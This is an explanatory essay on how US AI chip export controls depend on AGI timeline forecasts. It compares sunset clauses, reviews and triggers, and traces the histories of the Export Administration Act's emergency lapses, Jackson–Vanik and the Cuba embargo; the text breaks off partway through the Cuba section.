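# Sunset clauses, review triggers and adaptive design for security policies that depend on AI forecasts

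## Why some security policies depend on AI forecasts, and how a policy can be made to expire or change

A policy is forecast-dependent if its expected benefit changes greatly with a prediction. In AI policy the prediction is usually an AI timeline, a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. The best-known example is the US limits on sales of advanced AI chips to China, which began in 2022. Another example is public backing for very large data centres. Both policies have costs every year but are beneficial mainly if very capable AI arrives soon. Experts disagree about the date by decades, so some of these policies probably rest on a wrong forecast. Lawmakers have several ways to end or change a policy when new evidence weakens the case for it. One is the sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless someone renews it. Such measures have a mixed record, and security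 controls are often hard to remove once they are in place.

### How chip controls came to depend on a date

AI chips are processors specialised for training and running AI models, and American firms, above all Nvidia, design the best ones. When the United States denies these chips to China, Nvidia loses sales. Chinese firms also turn to Chinese chips, which gives Chinese chipmakers the revenue and customers they need to improve. But denying China the chips could have one large benefit, which is that the United States and its allies would hold the advantage if AI reached decisive military or economic capabilities while China was still short of chips.

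*US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a March 2025 brief from the International Center for Law & Economics, argues that the value of the controls depends on when transformative AI arrives. If it arrives within two or three years, the controls limit how much AI China can run, even if Chinese firms have copied the models. If it takes ten years or more, China will probably have its own chip industry, and the controls will mainly have reduced American firms' revenue and sped up China's drive for self-sufficiency. The brief quotes the chip analyst Dylan Patel, who expects China to win in the long run because of the restrictions, "unless AI does something in the short-term".

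Supporters of the controls have said openly when they expect powerful AI to arrive. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027". The extracts in *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* include his conclusion that if China could not get millions of chips, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least temporarily. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) similarly argues that tighter controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months in time for transformative AI, which the company expects by 2028. Anthropic gains commercially from the controls because it competes with Chinese AI firms, while Nvidia would gain from their repeal.

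Whether the controls are worth their cost depends heavily on when decisive AI is expected to arrive. Suppose they cost K, and are worth B to the United States if decisive AI arrives before China can make enough good chips, and nothing otherwise. They are worth having when p × B is greater than K, where p is the probability that the AI arrives first. Someone who puts p at 65% should accept costs of up to 65% of B, while someone who puts it at 20% should accept no more than 20% of B.

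The controls themselves change p, and in both directions. They slow Chinese chipmaking. ICLE cites the analyst Gregory Allen's finding that equipment restrictions held SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, to the low tens of thousands of advanced wafers a month, when it had planned for hundreds of thousands. But a ban on foreign chips also gives SMIC's customers, China's chip designers, a captive market. The technology writer Ben Thompson, whom ICLE also discusses, would therefore drop the controls on finished chips and tighten those on chipmaking machines, because the machine controls delay China's progress without shielding its chip designers from foreign competition.

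Figures from 2026 partly support both sides. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Associated Press that the company had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls (*Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China*, carried by ChinaTechNews, 2026). By the first half of 2026 its share of China's data-centre AI chips was 34%, according to IDC figures in *Huawei Gains Ground in China's AI Chip Market, Nvidia's Share Falls* (China Money Network, 2026). Anthropic, which disputes that the controls have sped up China's chipmaking, cites an analysis in which Huawei produces only 4% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It adds that Beijing's big chip programmes began years before the controls. These figures are compatible because Chinese firms have taken much of their home market without coming near Nvidia's worldwide output. Supply in China is also tight. Kok, Yew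 and Ng report in *Jensen Huang is back* (2026) that SMIC is running at 98% of capacity and that buyers wait more than a year for the latest chips. So the controls have made computing power scarce in China for now, but it is too early to observe whether they will also have created a strong competitor by 2035.

If AI comes later than the forecast, the losses build up slowly. Each year means more lost sales and somewhat better Chinese chips, but there is no single day when the policy has plainly failed. ICLE also sees a military risk, because China would have less to lose from a war over Taiwan if it no longer depended on Taiwan's chip factories.

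If AI arrives sooner than forecast, the damage is abrupt. If a control lapsed or loosened a year earlier, the chips sold since then cannot be recalled. Some measures would also be too slow to help. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that new chip factories matter over the next decade but not before 2028, so if AI arrived very early, the location of the chips would already be settled. A commenter who works on chip exports replied that controls on sales matter a great deal if AI arrives between 2025 and 2035, and that China could catch up substantially after that. Further discussion persuaded the original poster that export controls, unlike factory policy, probably would matter.

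These policies also depend on predictions other than the timeline. Jake Sullivan, who was US national security adviser when the controls began, describes eight possible worlds with Feldman in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan and Feldman, 2026). The worlds are built from three questions: whether AI progress leads to superintelligence or levels off, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing for the frontier. If superintelligence is near and hard to copy, and China is racing for it, Sullivan and Feldman would tighten controls "to the limits of enforceability". If China has a workable supply of its own chips, they consider chip controls nearly useless. They advise officials to ask which policies the government could reverse if the predicted future changes.

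### How far the forecasts differ

On 25 November 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "minimal AGI" (artificial general intelligence) before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* explains that Legg uses the term for an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Legg expected full AGI, which includes feats such as devising new scientific theories, three to six years after that. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that fellow co-founder Demis Hassabis now expects AGI within two to three years.

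The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives far later dates. The institute polled AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records at predicting world events) between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance that it happens by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

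Part of the gap comes from the definitions, since the institute's is much stricter than Legg's minimal one. But Legg expects even full AGI in the early 2030s, about fifteen years earlier than the panel does. For the calculation above, multiplying the panel's 80% by its 25% gives roughly a one-in-five chance of AGI by 2039. If China needs until 2035 to make enough good chips, an official who trusts the panel should put p below 20%. An official who trusts Legg, and who thinks minimal AGI is already decisive, should put it at 65% or more. The two officials could want opposite policies even if they agreed on every fact about chips.

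Recent experience favours the shorter forecasts, at least over short periods. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. In a small example from the institute's own survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. The evaluation group METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed in May. The 2050 forecast could still be right, because a forecaster can misjudge a benchmark by months but correctly predict which kinds of work will take decades to automate.

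Forecasts can also change faster than laws. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent* (February 2026) defended looser chip controls on the ground that AI progress seemed "to have hit a wall". The reasoning was sound given that premise, but the premise proved wrong within months. In April, Anthropic gave selected partners a model called Mythos Preview, and the makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A licensing policy based only on the Brookings argument would have needed revision within a year. Officials seldom state their forecasts at all. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) criticizes both the Biden and Trump administrations for not properly considering where AI is heading beyond its current abilities. ICLE asks policymakers to state their forecasts openly, include measures for checking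 them, and reassess them regularly.

### Four devices for ending or changing a policy

Reassessment needs some legal form. The forms differ most in what happens when nobody acts, which in a busy legislature is the usual case.

| Device | What it does | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | Ends a law or rule on a set date unless someone renews it | The policy ends |
| Scheduled review | Obliges someone to reassess the policy at set intervals | The policy continues |
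| Trigger | Changes the policy, or forces a decision about it, once someone makes a stated observation | The policy continues until the observation; after that, an automatic trigger changes it |
| Power delegated to an agency | Lets officials change the rule without a new law | The rule stays as the agency last left it |

A hypothetical ban on selling a certain chip could be made to expire or change in four ways. A sunset clause would end the ban on 1 January 2030 unless Congress voted to keep it. A scheduled review would require the Commerce Department to report on the ban every three years, but the ban would stand if Congress ignored a recommendation to repeal it. A trigger might end the ban once Chinese factories produced a stated number of comparable chips a year. Delegated power would let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rewrite the ban whenever it saw reason to. BIS is the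 part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls on civilian and dual-use goods.

Each device has weaknesses. A sunset date itself depends on a forecast, and the law expires on that date regardless of the evidence at the time. A trigger needs a measurable proxy for what matters and someone assigned to measure it, though there are methods for choosing such proxies in advance. Delegated power lets officials change rules quickly, but they can tighten rules as easily as loosen them, and the next administration can reverse their changes. Chatham House argues that inconsistent American positions on chips have already left supply-chain partners unable to plan even for the short term. Many rules also apply above a threshold, such as a certain chip speed. If nobody updates the threshold as chips improve, the rule covers more and more ordinary products without anyone having decided that it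 should.

### Why a control may outlive its reason

The ratchet effect is the tendency of powers or controls to grow in a crisis and not shrink back fully afterwards. The economist Robert Higgs made the case for it in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). According to the Independent Institute's summary, the book attributes the growth of American government to crises, ideology and weakening constraints on the state. Higgs writes in *Government Growth* that governments gave up much, but not all, of their wartime expansion after the two world wars, and that the new powers became "lodged in the statute books", in administrative decisions and in court rulings. New York City's rent controls, for example, date from the Second World War. British government spending was 12.7% of national output in 1913, 26.2% in 1920 and 30.0% in 1937.

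The economist Tyler Cowen objected (quoted in Econlib 2014) that most of this growth would have come without war. Sweden stayed out of both world wars, had a fairly mild depression, and still built one of the largest governments in the rich world. Higgs's own table supports Cowen, since it shows Swedish government spending rising from 31% of output in 1960 to 60% in 1980, two decades of peace. The objection is strong against the ratchet as an explanation of the total size of government, but much weaker against the narrower claim that matters for export controls, which is that a particular emergency power tends to survive the emergency.

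Another obstacle is lock-in, where ending a policy is more burdensome than never starting it would have been, because people, laws or assets have adapted to it. The chip controls may already be an example. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to license sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. According to an article in Lawfare, Beijing then discouraged Chinese labs from buying it, to push demand towards Chinese chips. Kok and colleagues add that Beijing withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s waiting to enter from Hong Kong. By November 2026 Nvidia had stopped shipping its licensed chips to China, after $2.4 billion of sales in the latest quarter, and had left the country out of its sales forecast, according to Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*. Lifting the ban did not bring back the old market, though some of it would have gone anyway, since China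 wanted its own chips long before 2022.

Several mechanisms could produce a ratchet or a lock-in. The simplest is one-sided blame. An official who relaxes a control is easy to blame if an adversary puts the goods to military use, but no one is easy to blame for the sales and research lost to a useless control. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* calls the harm from controlling too little obvious, and the harm from controlling too much "equally dire but more complicated to explain".

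Organised beneficiaries can also make a policy hard to end. Sullivan and Feldman count export controls among the policies that implicitly subsidise the American AI industry, because they hold back its strongest competitors, and firms seldom lobby against a subsidy. But Nvidia, one of the richest companies in the world, has argued loudly for sales to China. Agencies built around a rule also have a reason to keep it, since their licensing staff, budgets and expertise would lose their purpose if it ended. Codification, which means writing an executive policy into statute, removes the quickest way to end it, because the executive can no longer revoke it and only Congress can.

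The adversary also adapts. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites research on Chinese "design-out" and "design-around" responses to the chip controls, which weaken the controls over time. This adaptation removes the reason for the controls and also much of the benefit of lifting them, because the foreign customers have gone elsewhere.

### How long a pointless policy lasts

Suppose that a policy has just lost its reason, that a review comes every T years, and that at each review the policy survives with probability r. It then ends at any given review with probability 1 − r, so on average it takes 1/(1 − r) reviews to end it, and the policy lasts

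T / (1 − r) years on average.

A policy that is reviewed more often can last longer if each review is less likely to end it. If Congress reviews a policy every year and renews it with 95% probability each time, the policy lasts 1/0.05 = 20 years on average. If the review happens only every five years but has a 50% chance of ending the policy each time, the policy lasts 5/0.5 = 10 years on average. After 40 years, the policy reviewed yearly has about a 13% chance of still being in force, compared with about 0.4% for the one reviewed every five years.

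The same formula covers sunset clauses and scheduled reviews, but r differs. For a sunset clause, r is the chance that a majority votes to renew the policy. For a scheduled review, r is the chance that no majority forms to repeal it, which will usually be higher. A sunset clause loses the advantage of a lower r if renewal becomes a formality.

The formula assumes the reviews are independent, so that surviving one doesn't change a policy's odds of surviving the next. Real reviews are rarely independent, because the same committee hears the same witnesses and the beneficiaries become more entrenched every year. Suppose half of a group of policies have a 91% chance of renewal each year and the other half have a 99% chance. The average chance is still 95%, but the first half last about 11 years on average and the second half 100, so the overall average is nearly 56 years instead of 20.

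## The Export Administration Act: an expired law kept in force by yearly emergencies

The Export Administration Act of 1979 was the main US law on exports of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses). It had a sunset clause, and it expired six times between 1983 and 2001. Each time, the president declared the expiry a national emergency and kept the Commerce Department's export rules in force under a different statute. Presidents controlled exports this way for most of the years until 2018, when Congress passed a permanent law.

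### A temporary law and its backstop

American peacetime export controls grew out of the Second World War. Congress said afterwards that it wanted to end wartime controls, but it kept extending export controls for fixed periods, at first to stop foreign demand from pushing up prices at home. According to *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021), a Congressional Research Service report, the Cold War then gave Congress a new reason to keep them. The Export Control Act of 1949 was due to lapse in 1951, but Congress kept renewing it for almost twenty years with few amendments.

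By the 1970s Congress was missing its deadlines to renew the export control law. *The Strange New World of United States Export Controls* (Harris and Bialos, 1985) lists four executive orders between 1972 and 1976 that bridged gaps in the law. All four relied on the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, which then gave presidents wide economic powers in any declared emergency.

In 1977 the Carter administration proposed making the export law permanent to end the problem. Congress refused, arguing that "such important regulatory legislation should be periodically reviewed". That same year it also created a way around the expiry date by passing the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president regulate foreign transactions after declaring a national emergency. The House report on the bill called emergencies "by their nature rare and brief", and noted that a president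 could use the bill to continue the Export Administration Regulations, the detailed rules on which goods need a licence, if the export law lapsed.

### The six lapses

The 1979 Act was first due to expire on 30 September 1983. Congress extended the deadline by two weeks and then missed the new one. The emergency dates below come from the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026).

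| Executive order | Emergency declared | Emergency ended | What Congress did about the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12444 | 14 October 1983 | 20 December 1983 | Revived it on 5 December 1983; two short extensions ran out on 30 March 1984 |
| 12470 | 30 March 1984 | 12 July 1985 | Renewed it in July 1985; it ran until September 1990 |
| 12730 | 30 September 1990 | 30 September 1993 | Renewed it in March 1993, until June 1994 |
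| 12923 | 30 June 1994 | 19 August 1994 | Extended it in July 1994, until 20 August |
| 12924 | 19 August 1994 | 4 April 2001 | Revived it in November 2000, until August 2001 |
| 13222 | 17 August 2001 | Still in force | Replaced it on 13 August 2018 |

One of these emergencies was in force for about 28 of the almost 35 years between October 1983 and August 2018. From 1994 onwards, the statute was in force for little more than ten months. The emergencies did not always end when the lapses did. Congress revived the Act in November 2000, but Order 12924 remained in effect for nearly five more months.

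### How a president renews an emergency

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 governs how long an emergency lasts. Congress passed it after committees found that the country had been in a continuous state of emergency for more than 40 years. The procedure has four steps:

1. The president declares an emergency and names the statute whose powers it will unlock, here IEEPA.
2. The emergency ends automatically on its anniversary unless the president publishes a notice of continuation in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and sends it to Congress. Trump (2017), in *Letter to Congressional Leaders on Continuation of the National Emergency*, sets out this rule, which gives the president a 90-day window for the notice.
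3. Every six months, each house of Congress is supposed to meet to consider a vote on ending the emergency. If neither house does so, the emergency continues.
4. Congress can end the emergency early by passing a joint resolution, but the president can veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses.

The fourth step was originally much easier. The 1976 Act let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which needs a simple majority in each house and no presidential signature. In June 1983, the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* on a law that let a single house overturn the attorney general's decision not to deport someone. The Court held that such a veto was unconstitutional because Congress must present legislation to the president for approval or rejection. Harris and Bialos concluded that the two-house veto in the emergency laws had the same defect, and Congress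 later replaced it with a joint resolution, which the president can veto. If every member votes, ending an emergency against the president's wishes now takes 290 representatives and 67 senators, up from 218 and 51.

The 1979 Act first lapsed less than four months after *Chadha*. Harris and Bialos point out that even the old majority vote would have been awkward to use, because Congress could only end the whole emergency. A member who disliked one export rule would have had to vote for a period with no dual-use controls.

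Casey, Rennack and Elsea (2024), in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, report that Congress did not attempt to end any IEEPA emergency until 2023. By January 2024 presidents had declared 69 of these emergencies, and 39 were still in force. Some experts call the yearly renewal a formality, and some odd cases on the Brennan Center's list support them. For example, fourteen months passed between two renewal notices for an emergency over Iran, so it technically lapsed for two months in 2018, yet presidents have kept renewing it.

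Presidents can still choose not to renew an emergency. In July 2026 the United States declined to extend a six-year-old emergency over China's national security law for Hong Kong, according to *香港國安法觸發緊急狀態6年後 美國決定不再延長* (2026), a report from Taiwan's Central News Agency. Presidents have also revoked emergencies over Nicaragua, South Africa, Libya and others. Automatic expiry therefore works when a president wants the emergency to end. No president wanted to end the export-control emergency, because letting it lapse would have lifted the controls on all dual-use trade.

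### How courts treated a lapsed law as an emergency

IEEPA requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from outside the United States. Order 12470 declared that, with the Act expired, foreigners' unrestricted access to American goods and technology was such a threat. Harris and Bialos doubted this, because the leakage of technology to adversaries was a permanent problem and the reason Congress had passed an export law. One could also argue that the threat came from inside the country, because Congress had caused it by failing to pass a bill.

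Judges were unwilling to decide the point. The leading case arose from the 1976 lapse, when Spawr Optical Research shipped laser mirrors to the Soviet Union without a licence. The defendants argued that President Ford had no power to keep the rules in force under the Trading with the Enemy Act. In 1982 a federal appeals court upheld their convictions. It asked only whether the controls were rationally related to the emergency Ford had invoked, and found that they were. Harris and Bialos expected courts to treat the existence of an emergency as a "political question", which the Constitution leaves to the elected branches. Once a judge accepts the lapse as an emergency, continuing the lapsed rules is obviously a rational response.

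Congress also helped the government's case by continuing to fund the licensing staff during the lapses, including for fiscal year 1985, when the Commerce Department asked for about $22.7 million. Harris and Bialos read this as a sign that Congress accepted the arrangement.

### What the emergency powers lacked

IEEPA was a weaker basis for the rules in several ways, and in the 1980s the largest gap was in penalties. For a wilful violation, the regulations under the 1979 Act allowed fines on a company of up to $1 million or five times the value of the exports, whichever was greater. IEEPA capped the fine at $50,000. A company that knowingly shipped $2 million of forbidden equipment risked a fine of $10 million while the Act was in force, but only $50,000 during a lapse. Under IEEPA, individuals still faced up to ten years in prison, but the maximum civil fine for breaking a national security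 control fell from $100,000 to $10,000.

The legal basis for enforcement was also less certain. The Commerce Department relied on denial orders, which bar a person or firm from exporting, and often used temporary ones to get information from suspects during an investigation. IEEPA does not mention denial orders, but Harris and Bialos thought courts would probably allow them under the president's general power to prohibit exports. The department's agents also lost the arrest powers the Act had given them and had to work as specially appointed deputy marshals.

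The Act kept licence applications confidential, which mattered to exporters because the applications reveal their customers and products. Once the Act lapsed, it was a questionable basis for refusing freedom-of-information requests, and requesters sued. In 2003 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the government in *Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control v. Department of Commerce*, which preserved the protection after years of doubt.

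The lapse helped exporters in one respect. The 1979 Act exempted licensing decisions from ordinary judicial review, but IEEPA does not. After the department refused Nuclear Pacific a licence to sell lead glass windows to India, a district court held in June 1984 that it could review the refusal. Harris and Bialos expected this to help few other exporters, since most judges would defer to the executive on foreign policy.

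Relying on IEEPA also gave presidents more freedom, because it has no equivalent of the 1979 Act's instructions to the Commerce Department on how to run the controls. Presidents kept the old rules during the early lapses, but IEEPA did not require them to, and the most extensive revision of the period took place while no export statute was in force. From 2009 the Obama administration moved many less sensitive military parts from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's more flexible one, and created a licence exception for low-risk destinations. Total licence applications under the two systems fell from 104,133 in 2010 to 71,294 in 2018, according to the report by Fergusson and colleagues.

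### Why Congress did not renew the Act

Nearly everyone in Congress wanted export controls of some kind, but the renewal bills failed over particular provisions. In 1983 and 1984 the House and Senate passed very different versions, and a joint committee spent seven months settling all but two of their differences. The Senate wanted the Defense Department to review exports to friendly countries when there was a clear risk that the goods would be diverted to hostile ones. The House wanted sanctions on apartheid South Africa, including a ban on bank loans to its government.

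In October 1984 the Senate offered to give up its demand if the House gave up the ban on loans. The House refused and sent back a bill that dropped the Defense Department's review and kept the South African sanctions. The Senate set it aside and the session ended. Congress did not renew the Act until 1985, after another nine months under emergency powers.

Harris and Bialos warned in 1985 that a president who disliked a renewal bill could veto it and continue export controls under IEEPA. President George H. W. Bush did this in November 1990. The renewal Congress passed also required sanctions over chemical and biological weapons, and Bush vetoed it because he considered the sanctions too rigid. The same day, he declared a separate emergency over those weapons, and the export rules continued under Executive Order 12730.

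The last serious attempt before 2018 to pass a new Export Administration Act was a bill that the Senate approved in September 2001 by 85 votes to 14, with the administration's support. House committees wanted tighter controls and a stronger role for the Defense Department, and the full House never voted on it. The dispute over the department's role was by then almost twenty years old.

The IEEPA backstop probably made these failures more likely. If the controls had been about to end, legislators who wanted strict controls would have had to accept a looser bill or lose the controls altogether, and business-minded members would have faced blame for the first dangerous shipment. Because IEEPA kept the controls in force, each group could hold out for a bill it preferred.

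### The permanent law of 2018

Concern about China ended the deadlock. The Export Control Reform Act became law on 13 August 2018 as part of the annual defence authorisation act, alongside a law that tightened screening of foreign investment. Edward Royce, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said it would close gaps that could let potential adversaries acquire "cutting-edge technology like artificial intelligence and advanced semiconductors".

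The Act has no expiry date. It kept the existing regulations in effect until officials change them, and gave the Commerce Department broad powers to write new ones. It set the maximum criminal penalty at $1 million and 20 years in prison. It also required a process for identifying "emerging and foundational" technologies that need controls, and a review of the licence requirements for countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. The chip controls that began in 2022 rest on this Act, so Congress never has to vote to keep them.

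The Act left the 2001 emergency in place. It repealed most of the 1979 law but kept sections 11A, 11B and 11C, which provide for sanctions on foreigners who break multilateral export controls or help to spread missiles and chemical or biological weapons. It requires the president to carry out these sanctions under IEEPA, which can be used only in a declared emergency. International Trade Compliance Update (2019) quotes this reason for continuing the emergency from the notice of August 2019, and the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Export Control Regulations* (2025) repeats it.

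The most recent yearly renewal of Order 13222, the 25th, is the House of Representatives' *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Export Control Regulations* (2026), dated 13 August 2026 and published in the Federal Register the next day. The emergency now supports only a small remnant of the old system, but the 2025 notice still described the threat as "related to the expiration" of the 1979 Act, seven years after Congress had repealed most of it. Congress could make the yearly notice unnecessary with a short amendment giving the three sections their own legal basis.

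### Whether the sunset clause failed

The clause arguably failed. It did not end a single control in 35 years, nor did it produce the periodic review that Congress had wanted in 1977, since Congress renewed the Act only once between 1994 and 2018, for ten months. In the meantime, violators faced smaller fines, and presidents could ignore limits that Congress had written into the Act. In the earlier formula, the chance of surviving each review was close to 100% for export controls, because survival now required a president's signature on a one-page notice instead of a majority in Congress.

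The more favourable reading is that the sunset clause gave Congress bargaining power and that its drawbacks were bearable. Licensing continued and the courts upheld the rules. The executive needed Congress to pass a proper statute, because IEEPA's penalties were low and its legal basis for confidentiality and denial orders was uncertain. Some evidence supports this reading. The 1983 deadline led to two years of serious argument about the Defense Department and South Africa, and to a substantially amended Act in 1985. The official title of the law that revived the Act in November 2000 begins "To provide for increased penalties".

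This second reading fits the 1980s better than the years that followed. Congress had bargaining power only insofar as the emergency powers served the executive less well than the statute, and that difference shrank. Bush's 1990 veto showed that a president could manage without the Act. In 2007 Congress raised IEEPA's maximum criminal penalties to $1 million and 20 years in prison, the same as in the later 2018 Act, which gave the executive much of what it still needed from a new export law. After that, the lapse did the executive little harm and gained Congress little. The 2018 Act was a response to China's rise and was not forced by an expiry date.

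The problems were tolerable partly because presidents acted with restraint, though the law did not require it. Harris and Bialos proposed amending IEEPA so that a president would have to keep the lapsed regulations without material change until Congress acted. That would have made a lapse less attractive to a president who wanted to escape the statute's limits, but it would also have frozen the rules while Congress was deadlocked. If the amendment had applied from 1994 to 2018, it would have blocked the Obama reforms and left Cold War limits on technology that had since become ordinary.

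## Jackson–Vanik and the Cuba embargo: trade restrictions that outlived their first reasons

Congress gave the Export Administration Act an expiry date, but it tied two other trade restrictions to conditions abroad. The Jackson–Vanik amendment of 1974 denied ordinary tariff rates to communist countries that would not let their people leave. The Helms–Burton Act of 1996 keeps the trade embargo on Cuba in force until Cuba has a different kind of government. Russia met the emigration condition by the early 1990s but stayed under the amendment until December 2012. Cuba has never met the conditions of Helms–Burton, and the embargo is still in force 35 years after the end of the Soviet Union, whose alliance with Cuba was one of the original reasons for it.

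### The emigration condition

In 1951 the United States withdrew its ordinary tariff rates, now called "normal trade relations", from the Soviet Union and nearly every other communist country. A chance to restore them came in the early 1970s, but in late 1972 the Soviet Union severely restricted emigration, which affected Soviet Jews most. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik added a section to the Trade Act of 1974 that withheld ordinary tariffs and US government credit from any communist country that denied its citizens the right to emigrate, charged more than a nominal tax on emigration or its paperwork, or charged people more than a nominal sum for wanting to leave. *The Jackson-Vanik Amendment* (Pregelj, 2005) describes the amendment as a direct reaction to the Soviet restrictions.

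A country could regain ordinary tariffs in two ways. The president could find that it fully complied with the condition, and then had to repeat the finding in a report to Congress every June and December. Or the president could waive the condition for a year at a time, on the ground that a waiver would encourage freer emigration. Either way, the country first needed a trade agreement that Congress had approved, and Congress could overturn the president's decision by joint resolution.

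Under either route, a country's status stayed temporary, even if it complied for decades, because only a new act of Congress could make it permanent.

### Russia's eighteen years of compliance

Russia received ordinary tariffs under a waiver from June 1992, and under a finding of full compliance from September 1994, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Permanent Normal Trade Relations (PNTR) Status for Russia and U.S.-Russian Economic Ties* (2013). Another 36 half-yearly reports came due before Congress released Russia from the Jackson–Vanik amendment, and lawmakers raised almost no opposition to them. Russian leaders called the amendment a Cold War relic and were especially annoyed when Congress released Ukraine in 2006, having already released Georgia, Kyrgyzstan and Armenia.

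By 2001 even the groups that the amendment was meant to help wanted Russia released from it. The organised American Jewish community had agreed to seek Russia's "graduation", according to the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute. That November President George W. Bush wrote to the chairman of NCSJ, a group that speaks for Jews in the former Soviet Union, that Russia had allowed free emigration for nearly a decade and deserved permanent status. A House hearing followed in April 2002. The administration asked the next Congress to act, but the three bills introduced there went no further, according to Cooper (2006), a trade specialist at the Congressional Research Service.

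Delaying repeal of the Jackson–Vanik amendment did little practical harm. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Reassessing Jackson-Vanik Amendment* explains that a country with conditional status had the same tariffs and access to credit as one with permanent status, and was very unlikely to lose them. Importers therefore had almost nothing to gain from repeal. A member of Congress who pushed for it would have spent time on a favour to Moscow. The Wilson Center's *U.S.-Russian Relations* notes that the amendment's defenders still valued it as a symbol of freedom and democracy.

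Jackson–Vanik could put American exporters at a disadvantage after 22 August 2012, when Russia joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) after 19 years of negotiation. WTO members must give each other ordinary tariffs "immediately and unconditionally", but Jackson–Vanik made Russia's status conditional. The United States therefore had to opt out of WTO rules in its trade with Russia. As a result, many of the promises Russia had made to join might not have applied to American firms, while their competitors in Europe and Asia could rely on all of them. US exports to Russia were worth $10.7 billion that year.

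The House voted for repeal by 365 to 43 in November 2012. The Senate followed by 92 to 4 in December, and President Obama signed the bill on the 14th. The same law contained the Magnitsky Act, which imposed sanctions on people linked to the imprisonment and death of the Russian lawyer Sergei Magnitsky. Members who wanted to keep some pressure on Russia over human rights could therefore vote to end the old restriction.

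WTO entry did not always have this effect. Tajikistan joined in 2013 and Kazakhstan in 2015, and presidents had certified both as compliant since 1997. Both were still under the amendment in December 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Jackson-Vanik Amendment and Permanent Normal Trade Relations* (2023). Members of Congress had introduced bills to release them since the early 2000s, but none had left committee. The most likely reason is that the United States traded little with either country. In 2012 it exported $884 million of goods to Kazakhstan and $54 million to Tajikistan.

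### China's yearly votes

From 1980, China's trade status also depended on a yearly waiver, but Congress fought over it. After the Chinese army killed protesters in Beijing in June 1989, opponents of the waiver brought it before the House every year from 1990 to 2001. The House voted to end it in 1990, 1991 and 1992, but the Senate did not. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush vetoed two bills that would have attached new conditions to renewal, and the Senate failed to override either veto. The debates were mostly about political prisoners, weapons sales and American jobs, and seldom about emigration.

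In 2000 Congress agreed to make China's status permanent, by 237 votes to 197 in the House and 83 to 15 in the Senate. The change took effect after China joined the WTO in December 2001. In exchange, the law gave critics a commission to monitor human rights in China, and the later law on Russia also included a concession to critics.

China got permanent status more than ten years before Russia, even though Congress disputed China's status every summer and hardly anyone disputed Russia's. The disputes probably helped, because American companies that bought from China faced a yearly risk of much higher tariffs and lobbied hard to remove it. Russia's review posed no such risk, so nobody worked to end it. China's market was also far larger, which alone might explain the difference. But the comparison suggests that a review can prolong a measure if it causes too little trouble for anyone to seek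 repeal.

### The Cuba embargo from 1960 to 1996

The embargo began in October 1960, when the Eisenhower administration stopped most exports to Cuba because Fidel Castro's government had seized American-owned businesses. President Kennedy proclaimed an embargo on all trade in February 1962, as Castro built a communist state allied with the Soviet Union. The Treasury's Cuban Assets Control Regulations of July 1963 extended the embargo to most financial transactions and froze Cuban government assets. The Congressional Research Service's *Cuba Sanctions* (2018) calls these regulations the main body of embargo rules.

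The embargo lost its original strategic reason when Soviet support for Cuba ended in 1991, but Congress then tightened it twice. The Cuban Democracy Act of 1992 barred foreign subsidiaries of American companies from trading with Cuba, and ships that had traded there from loading or unloading in the United States for 180 days without a licence. President Clinton had resisted the second bill, the Helms–Burton Act, but he signed it 17 days after the Cuban air force shot down aircraft flown by a Miami exile group on 24 February 1996, killing four people.

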